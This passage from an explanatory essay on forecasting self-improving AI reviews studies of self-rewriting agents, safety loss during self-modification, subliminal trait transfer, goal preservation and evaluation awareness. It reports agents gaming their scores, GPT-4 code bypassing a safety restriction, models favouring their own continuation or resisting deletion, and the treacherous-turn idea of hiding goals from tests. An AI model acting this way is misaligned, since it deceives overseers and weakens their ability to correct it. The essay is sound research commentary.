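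They also gave the finished scaffold to other models, which is especially useful for prediction:

| Model | SWE-bench score with the original scaffold | With the evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

With the original scaffold, the three models scored within four points of one another, and o3-mini was slightly ahead. With the evolved scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far ahead, which no one could have predicted from the original scores alone. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to o3-mini, an OpenAI model, because the scaffold evolved around a Claude model. Still, models with similar scores can gain very different amounts from better tools.

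### When a model makes its own improver worse

An earlier experiment compared how well different models could improve themselves. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve.

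To do this, they needed a score for improvers. They used the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces on some other task:

score of improver *I* = average of *u*(*I*(*s*))

Here *s* is a starting solution, *I*(*s*) is the improver's version of it, and *u* measures how good that version is. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this average, and the new improver is used in the next round, while the language model stays the same.

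The main task was to work out a hidden rule from strings of ones and zeros, some of which had the wrong label. With GPT-4, the improver got better on average over the first few rounds. A version from one of these runs also beat the original on five tasks that had not been used to improve it. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one of them, a well-known logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another.

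With GPT-3.5, the improver got worse on average, and only 12% of runs produced a gain of at least 3%. With Mixtral, an open model, it also got worse, but more slowly, because most of Mixtral's changes had little effect. GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies, replacing bits of text at random, did little damage to a short solution but could break the improver's own longer code.

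GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, scoring 65% to 61% with the original improver, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote complicated solutions that ran out of time. As with the evolved scaffold, the first score was a poor predictor of which model would benefit.

Extrapolating from weaker systems to stronger ones can fail. A researcher who had tested only GPT-3.5 and Mixtral would have concluded that models make their improvers worse, and would have had no reason to expect GPT-4 to make them better. A small difference in the quality of each rewrite can cause this reversal because the changes compound. An improver that gets 5% better each round is 63% better after ten rounds, while one that gets 5% worse each round is 40% worse.

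The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from three models and one task, with five runs for GPT-4 and 25 for the others. GPT-4 also differed from the other two in much besides general ability. The result shows that the direction of self-improvement can change between models, but not where the change happens or whether it is sudden.

One rewritten program in the experiment also clearly gamed its score. It returned its answers in a format that Zelikman and colleagues hadn't expected, and their scoring code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%. GPT-4 also wrote code that bypassed a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5, so a test of the weaker model would again have been misleading.

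### Later self-improving agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a good score is a good parent, but an agent that solves tasks well may still be bad at producing better agents. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025 to address this problem. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, a quantity called "clade-level metaproductivity". (A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.) Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this quantity could simulate Schmidhuber's original Gödel Machine.

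A real system can't measure how well an agent's descendants will do before creating them, so it has to estimate this from the few it has already created. Anyone trying to predict self-improvement from test scores faces the same difficulty, because a benchmark measures how well the present system does its work, not what its successors will be like.

Other systems differ in when or how they rewrite themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its own tools while working on a programming task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, applies a method called "comparative evolution" to coding agents.

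The system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of the 2026 systems to the growth question. It comes from researchers at Meta and several universities, including some who built the Darwin Gödel Machine. That machine could change its own code, but it couldn't change the human-written procedure that determined what it worked on next. *Hyperagents* lets the agent rewrite this procedure too, to test whether a system can get better at improving itself and whether that skill carries over to other work.

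On the full Polyglot programming benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, doing about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its advantage was clearer outside programming. When it learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept, it reached 71%, while the original system mostly failed to produce usable answers. The original reached 59% after people adapted it to the task by hand.

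Zhang and colleagues then took the improvement procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and training simulated robots, and applied them to a new task, marking solutions to very hard mathematics problems. They kept each procedure fixed for 50 rounds. The evolved procedures raised the marking agent's score from 0 to 63%, while the original procedure left it at 0. Almost all the benefit came from the procedure rather than from the agent that had done the earlier tasks, which is good evidence that the system had learned something general about how to improve an agent. However, the starting agent scored 0 only because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so the size of the jump is less impressive than it looks.

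If such gains compounded, a system that started with a better procedure should pull further ahead over time. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the procedures keep changing for 200 rounds. The systems that started with the better procedure reached 64% and the others reached 61%, but with five runs of each, the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the better procedure seems to have made the gains come sooner without raising the final level. Zhang and colleagues think the results support the possibility of compounding, since progress gets harder near the top of a benchmark, but they acknowledge they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

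### The fixed model and the fixed test

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents all leave the underlying language model unchanged. They search for better ways to use the model's existing abilities, and there is presumably a limit to how much a better scaffold can get out of it. A company can raise that limit by training a new model. These experiments therefore leave out the growth model's link from better algorithms to more capable language models. Zhang and colleagues imagined that the Darwin Gödel Machine might one day rewrite its own training code, but training a new model would have cost far too much for their experiment.

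The tests also stay fixed, so scores must level off as they approach 100%, even if the system's ability keeps rising. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments whether self-improvement itself eventually stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper says it is unknown whether the system would have kept improving after 80 rounds.

Letting the system write its own tests would remove the ceiling, but it could then make the tests easier, much as the agent in the chess example could replace its goal with one that was always satisfied. Even with a fixed test, a system may improve its score in ways nobody wanted. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no sign of harmful behaviour, but it warns that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make a safety problem worse.

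Chen and colleagues found that the choice of tests also determines whether the gains are real. When their agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Of the 1,601 methods the agents produced, 39 involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers caught the cheating with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, but they point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

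These experiments are tiny compared with the work of an AI company. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks and produces 80 agents, while a company may spend months on one new model. Short experiments are also better at revealing problems that show up quickly. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each test of a fix would then take days, and safety research might progress more slowly than capabilities that are easier to measure.

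We can therefore infer very little about how fast a company would progress from the exact rates of improvement in these systems. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful. Three findings probably hold for larger systems too: many attempts can make up for weak judgement when the score is reliable, agents will sometimes exploit a faulty score, and the best performer isn't always the best at producing improvements.

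### Varying the strength of the model

The most informative next experiment would run the same self-modifying system with a series of models, from weak to strong. Ideally, it would use five or six models from one company, so that they differed mainly in capability, and give each the same starting scaffold and number of rounds. Each model would rewrite the scaffold, and the same separate model would attempt the test tasks every time, so any difference in the results would come from the quality of the rewrites. This is practical because the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on Polyglot already divided the work this way, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewriting the code and o3-mini attempting the tasks.

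The experimenters could fit a curve to the weaker models and publish a prediction for the strongest before testing it. The prediction should succeed if the gains rose smoothly with capability, but it would fail if they stayed near or below zero and then rose quickly, as the STOP results suggest they might. The gains might also shrink again for the strongest models, which may need less help from a scaffold. Five two-week runs for each of six models would take 60 weeks of running time, although many could happen at once.

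Zelikman and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment when they compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Three models from 2023, tested on one task, are too few to fit a curve, and all three are far weaker than the models now helping to build their successors. The tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine's finished scaffold also used several models, but only after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done all the rewriting. Those tests measure how well different models use an improved scaffold, not how well they would have improved it.

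## Experiments on whether goals and behaviour survive modification

The experiments with self-rewriting agents mostly measured how much better the agents became at their tasks. To learn what else changed, researchers have to measure a behaviour under the same conditions before and after a modification, and repeat this over many modifications. Suppose an agent refuses 95 out of 100 harmful requests, rewrites part of itself, and then refuses 90. The drop could be chance if the agent's answers vary from one run to the next. If it's real, the next rewrite might reduce refusals by another five, to zero, or not at all, and researchers would have to test more rewrites to find out.

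Nearly all the evidence is about behaviour, such as refusing a request or naming a favourite animal. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of a system's goals, especially if the system behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that changed themselves by training their own model, storing memories, making or adopting tools, or rearranging their workflow. They call such changes "misevolution" when they lead to unintended harm.

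For the first route, they tested models from Absolute-Zero, a system in which one language model invents programming tasks and trains itself by solving them. Every model gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training. When they ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually. The effect didn't require harmful training data. Some of the models were base versions, though, which had little safety training to lose.

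Another agent, which learned to use a computer by practising on tasks it had failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Memory could do similar damage without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. They also tested workflows, using a program that searched for the arrangement of steps that best solved ordinary coding problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and picked one. When the request was harmful, it could pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper had warned that selecting for a score that leaves out safety might have this effect.

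The table shows the results for these two agents, and what happened when Shao and colleagues added a short instruction to fix the problem.

| Route | Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
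| Workflow | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions helped, but neither agent became as safe as it had been originally. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero's self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Part of the memory agent's decline may come from having a page of coding advice in its prompt, rather than from anything specific it had learned.

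The tool experiments are weaker evidence about whether safeguards survive modification because they didn't compare agents before and after a change. The agents may never have had the safeguards. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in about two-thirds of cases. When Shao and colleagues offered agents public code with malicious parts hidden in it, even the most cautious model refused only 7% of the time. An instruction to check for danger raised this to 69%.

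In one memory experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with high ratings. Someone watching the first 50 rounds would have had no reason to expect the collapse. The exact timing is uncertain because the test used only ten queries at a time.

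### Traits passed on through unrelated data

People can at least read an agent's stored memories. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass a trait to another model through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals:

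1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues random sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A "student", which is another copy of the same model, trains on these numbers without seeing the teacher's instruction.
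5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when Nief and colleagues used the model's default system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation) in both training and testing. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

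In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this condition. The instruction to love wolves shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and this slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it love wolves. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would probably not produce the same shift.

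This matters because developers often train models on other models' outputs (distillation). According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), developers rely on this process to transfer capabilities between model generations, and it can pass on misalignment in the same way as harmless preferences. A company could therefore remove every harmful sentence from a model's outputs and still pass on the model's harmful tendencies. Training the successor from a new base model should reduce this risk but may not remove it, because later work found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models of different designs.

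The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also nearly disappeared when they trained with the default system prompt but tested without it, with mentions of wolves falling from 50.4% to 12.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how often subliminal learning would occur in a company's own training.

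*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may also pick up a trait that is only similar to the teacher's. A test for the teacher's original trait would then miss the one the student picked up.

### Following a trait over many generations

The original experiments covered only one teacher and one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended this to a chain of ten generations. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to prefer owls and had it produce number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy produce numbers for training the next copy, and repeated the process.

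The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts. These figures come from three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because an unusually large share of their data passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

Vo and colleagues also measured the preference inside the models by checking how far each one's internal activity had moved in the direction associated with owls. When they removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal measure still detected the preference on every question. They then took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model, and added it to the original's activity. The original model began to mention owls even without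 a system prompt. Someone who had tested only behaviour without the system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

The preference for owls faded, but it is a harmless trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether seven other traits, including flattery and hostility to people, would grow stronger as models trained on their predecessors' outputs. When each generation started from the original model, the traits usually stayed level or faded. Only 12 of the 270 trials using free-form documents showed a trait rising by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Increases were also rare in another set of experiments, and when the researchers repeated some of those cases with new random seeds, the increases often disappeared.

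The results changed when Roe and colleagues continued training from the previous generation's weights and trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the models' answers often remained fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented traits from growing stronger.

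A trait can also appear in a model that didn't seem to have it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. They added the word "Excellent" to each request and trained each model to answer the original request as it would answer the altered one. The updated model then became its own teacher for the next step.

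After repeated training of this kind, one model complied with 97% of other harmful requests, up from 31%, and another complied with 94%, up from 26%. Both models did about as well as before at mathematics and following instructions, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra word slightly changes how an answer begins, and that repeated training amplifies the change. Adding "Do not help with my request" instead didn't make the models less safe.

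These figures come from the worst point in training before the models' answers broke down. Harmless requests caused the problem when the researchers had specially selected them, but not when they were random. The problem was also worse in larger models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, became slightly safer, while the largest, with 32 billion, saw its compliance with harmful requests rise by 64 percentage points. Someone who tested only the smallest model would have predicted the wrong direction, much as someone who saw GPT-3.5 fail to improve its own improver would have had no reason to expect GPT-4 to succeed.

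One explanation that fits most of these results is that small shifts add up when each model continues from the last one's weights. If every generation restarts from the same base, a trait has to pass through the training data, and some of it is lost. Only Roe and colleagues tested this directly, and the studies differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a company that kept training the same model would have more reason to worry about growing faults than one that restarted from the base each time. But restarting could weaken traits the company wanted to keep, if only the previous model's outputs passed them on.

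The direction of change also depends on the trait, so a measurement of one trait is a poor guide to what will happen to another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers gave models various faults and then trained them on labels the models had generated. Two of the training methods reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) in 80% of runs, but every method increased flattery more often than it reduced it.

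### Fifty changes are not fifty independent risks

A property with an independent 99% chance of surviving each generation has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9% per generation, the chance would be about 95%, and at 95% it would be about 8%. Testing can't easily distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Even if the true figure is 99%, there is a 37% chance that 100 test modifications will produce no failures.

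The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because successive generations often share a training method. Suppose one method in a hundred destroys the property immediately and the other 99 never harm it. A company that picks a method at random and keeps using it has a 99% chance of preserving the property for one generation, and the same chance of preserving it for 50.

Damage can also make further damage more likely. If the risk of loss starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each generation, the chance of surviving 50 generations is about 17%. The models that gradually became more willing to help with harmful requests may be closer to this case, because each step started from weights that earlier steps had already changed.

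Some losses may be hard to reverse. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares training on earlier models' outputs to genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare variants by chance. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 outputs, and the next model learns only from 10,000 random outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the behaviour. Later generations couldn't learn it from that model's outputs. A safeguard that matters only in unusual situations could be lost this way.

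A property can also last through many changes because something keeps restoring it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, in 54 runs. Values such as honesty and curiosity remained in the prompts, even in a run where GPT-4o wrote 101 versions. If each change carried an independent 1% risk of losing a value, the value would have only about a 37% chance of lasting that long. But the underlying model never changed, so it could keep putting its usual values back into the prompt. Stroganov also measured only the text of the prompts, and a model can write that it values honesty without being honest.

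The owl experiment shows that the rate of loss can change along a chain. The tenth generation mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers. The figure would have been about 0.3% if every generation had kept 55.6% of the previous generation's behaviour, as the first student did. The first step was unusual because the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that step, the share each generation kept still rose, from an average of 86% in the first half of the chain to 93% in the second.

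Vo and colleagues had more success with a power law, which allows the decline to slow down. They fitted it to the internal measure for generations one to seven. It predicted values of 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three generations, and the actual values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. Observation can therefore predict how a trait will change over a few more generations when the process stays the same. But they kept the model's size, the type of data and the training method fixed, and a self-improving system might change any of these.

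### Whether a capable system would protect its goals

These studies show that drift occurs in current systems, but not whether a more capable system would try to prevent it. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a sufficiently advanced goal-directed system usually would try, and Muehlhauser later argued the same against Goertzel. For example, a system that wanted to collect books would reject a change that made it want to burn them, because it would end up with fewer books. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of Omohundro's claim for the agents they call "realistic".

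If Omohundro is right, as AI systems become more capable, their goals could drift by accident less often and become harder to correct deliberately. Trends measured in systems that don't protect their goals would then be misleading about both. But a system that tried to keep its goals might still fail, because it could misjudge the effects of its own training or, as the Löbian obstacle illustrates, be unable to prove that its successor was trustworthy.

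Hao and Ho (2026) tested something close to Omohundro's prediction in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained copies of five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. They taught some copies that they were their weights or the running program, and others that they were their goal, preferences or whole family of models. The statements included no opinion about whether any of these things should be preserved.

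Hao and Ho then asked the original models and each copy to imagine that they had built a more capable successor and were about to retire. They could make the successor their own continuation, have it obey them ahead of the human operator, or have it follow the operator. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. Copies that identified with their goal, preferences or family made the successor their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time, while the other copies mostly still chose the operator.

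The most direct test of goal protection was Hao and Ho's proposal to replace the model's goal. Copies that identified with their goal refused the replacement only 8 percentage points more often than the original models did, while copies that identified with their weights refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 points more often.

These were all multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each copy only once. In other experiments, some models have acted to stop training from changing their values. Hao and Ho's results suggest that a model's idea of itself can affect what it tries to preserve, so protective behaviour might depend on what developers tell a model about itself as well as on its capability.

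## Why observed patterns may break as systems grow more capable

Vo and colleagues could predict how a preference for owls would fade because every generation in their chain went through the same process. Forecasts of self-improving AI can't assume the process will stay the same, because new abilities may appear without warning, AI may take over directing the research, systems may learn to behave differently when people test them, or capability may jump. Some of these changes would undermine forecasts of growth, and others forecasts of which goals and safeguards survive.

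### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until their training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Their scores then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many operations.

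Even the largest GPT-3 model, when given a single example, did no better than guessing on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design. PaLM, a later Google model with a broadly similar design, beat chance after 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, so the main obstacle was probably size. A training method may also help only models above a certain size. Fine-tuning on written instructions made a model with 8 billion weights worse at new tasks but made one with 68 billion better. Similarly, the Self-Taught Optimizer worked with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5.

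Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and has an independent chance *p* of getting each one right, its expected score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When *p* is 30%, the score is only 0.24%, so a test with 100 questions would probably record a zero.

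They checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

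Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But the researchers couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. All-or-nothing scores can also be the ones that matter, since a program with one wrong character may not run.

Later work has not fully supported either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On two multiple-choice tests, performance improved only once the loss fell below a certain point, even with continuous scores.

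*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why performance on multiple-choice tests is especially hard to predict. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will choose it if each wrong answer gets 10%, but not if one of them gets 35%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. On one science test, the probability of the right answer closely tracked computing power for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the probability was adjusted for those of the wrong answers, and using a continuous score instead of marking answers right or wrong didn't help.

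Smooth trends may also be less common than the scoring explanation suggests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with experimental details. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another.

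Chance explains some of the jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At some sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but training only one model at each size could show a sudden jump. The split also appeared with continuous scores, and when they retrained part of a real language model with 80 different seeds. An AI company usually can't afford to train its largest model many times, so for abilities like these it could at best forecast a probability of success.

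The most encouraging result for forecasters comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Their method gets information from models too weak to score above zero:

1. They give small models hints of varying strength, for example by showing them part of a worked solution.
2. They fit one equation to the scores, with model size and the strength of the hint as its inputs. More help turns out to have much the same effect as a larger model.
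3. They set the hint to zero in the equation and read off a forecast for a larger model.

Across several model families and tests, this method cut the typical error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the best case, it predicted a target model's score of 25.9% on school mathematics to within three points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the target's computing power. The usual method's prediction was 13 points too low.

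Somebody has to know the solution already to write the hints, so the method couldn't easily forecast when AI will solve open research problems. The method also assumes that the larger model belongs to the same family as the smaller ones. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and that people who rely on extrapolation will greatly underestimate progress because most of AI's future economic value lies in tasks it can't yet do.

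Thresholds therefore make growth harder, but not impossible, to predict. Average scores across many tests are steadier than scores on single tests, but a feedback loop might depend on one ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running. Preservation forecasts have a similar problem, because studying a model too weak to deceive anyone reveals little about whether a stronger one would. The objection would be weaker if forecasters published predictions for abilities that leading models almost entirely lack, and those predictions held for several generations of models.

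### When AI directs the research

In his argument with Hanson, Yudkowsky relied on Robert Lucas's point that people behave differently when policy changes, so past patterns may not hold. On this view, a forecast is reliable only if it uses relationships that the policy doesn't change.

Economists often use Fort Knox, where the United States stores much of its gold, to show that a pattern may not hold once the conditions behind it change. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, so a forecaster who looked only at the record of robberies might recommend dismissing the guards to save money. Similarly, if an AI company's models have never passed a serious fault to their successors while staff inspected the training data, that record is poor evidence about what would happen if the models inspected the data themselves.

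The parallel also applies to Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labour replaces computing power. The estimates are based on what companies chose to buy, and companies would choose differently if AI labour became nearly free. Forecasts can also change behaviour. A government that expects an intelligence explosion might prevent it by restricting AI research.

The Lucas critique fits AI research less well in other respects. Lucas was concerned with people who change their plans because they expect a different policy, whereas AI systems doing research would change the process mainly because their abilities differ from those of human researchers. Some relationships may not depend on who does the research. For example, a given design, dataset and amount of computing power should produce the same training loss whether a person or an AI starts the run. The critique also doesn't show whether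 progress would be faster or slower than the old pattern.

There is some evidence on which patterns survive a change in methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of open models to estimate the best score to expect from a given amount of computing power. The paper set this estimate so that 98% of models in one period scored below it, then checked how many models from the next period did. On four of six tests, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more of the newer models than expected scored above the estimate, because the best attainable score kept improving at the same amount of computing power.

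A pattern can therefore hold for knowledge and fail for mathematics at the same time. This is a mild test of Lucas's point, because the periods were mostly three months long, the check covered only amounts of computing power common to both periods, and people still directed the research. The check is still useful as a warning, because a cluster of new models above the old line suggests that the process has changed.

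Lucas's critique is mainly a problem for predicting growth. It also applies to predicting whether a property will be preserved, wherever human checking has kept that property in place. But AI is taking over research gradually, so forecasters have a chance to see whether the relationships are changing. If the same growth equation still worked when AI led 50% and then 75% of a company's research, the critique would be much weaker, though the equation could still fail when the last tasks are automated.

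Researchers could also measure some of the quantities directly for AI, perhaps by giving the same problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, ten times as many agents should make progress about four times as fast. If agents duplicate one another's work so much that λ is 0.3, they would make progress only about twice as fast. Such a trial wouldn't require assuming that AI researchers work together like human ones.

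### Systems that behave differently under test

An AI could also break a pattern deliberately, as in the treacherous turn Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, its makers could switch it off or retrain it, so it serves its own goals best by cooperating. Once it is strong enough that they can't stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. People might have a long, genuine record of AI becoming safer as it became more capable, and wrongly conclude that the next system would be safer still.

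The argument requires a system that has conflicting goals, understands its situation and can plan well enough to hide those goals. The system also needs some way to tell when misbehaving is safe. Recognising tests would help, and a small improvement in recognition can make a large difference. If a model misbehaves whenever it fails to notice a test, recognising 90% of tests gives it about a 12% chance of passing twenty tests in a row, while recognising 99% raises that chance to about 82%.

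Researchers measure evaluation awareness by showing models transcripts and asking which come from tests. A common score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the test higher scores 1.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. If so, developers could forecast it. But the study left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) then tested the claim on 11 models from three families, including Qwen, and found that it didn't hold. In two families, the internal signal of awareness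 either rose and then fell as size increased or was weaker in larger models. What the models represented internally also didn't always match what they expressed in their answers.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a weak trend with size across a larger set of open models. Those with up to 2 billion weights scored close to chance, and the best, with 14 billion, scored 0.714. People scored 0.819 in an earlier study. The score rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17, so one round of training could matter more than making the model ten times larger. If the trend continued, a model would need roughly 30 times as many weights as the best one to match people, but a change in training could let models match people much sooner.

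These models are much smaller than the leading ones. A model could recognise every test without having a hidden goal, and behave the same as it does outside tests. The measurements cover one condition for a treacherous turn, the ability to recognise tests, but don't show whether any model would attempt one.

A common reply to Bostrom is that deception takes practice, so weaker systems should attempt it and get caught, warning people before any system is good enough to fool everyone. Some of the agents in the study of known faults did cheat in ways that a monitor easily noticed. But developers who train away the behaviour they catch might leave only the kind they can't see. The reply also holds only if systems become inclined to deceive before they become good at it.

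Strategic behaviour is the most serious of these objections for preservation, because a model with a good record may have behaved well only for strategic reasons. It matters less for growth, because even if a model deliberately did badly on tests of its ability, the company would have other evidence from the work its models do. The objection would weaken if models behaved the same way in ordinary use as in tests, and if researchers could reliably find hidden goals in models that other researchers had secretly trained to have them. The methods for finding those goals would still have to work on models more capable than any in the trials.

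### The sharp left turn

A system could also lose its good behaviour without planning to. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work well in areas very different from their training. He compares this with how humans reshape the world and chimpanzees don't. He expects the systems' alignment not to generalise along with their capabilities, and wrote in a follow-up post that the turn is likely to break many of the alignment properties a system already has.

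Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and produced people who could invent contraception. Their intelligence still worked in a new environment, but their desires no longer reliably led to reproduction. In the same way, an AI might learn general skills along with habits that only resemble what its developers wanted. Physical results correct an AI's mistakes about engineering, but nothing outside the AI automatically corrects a wrong goal.

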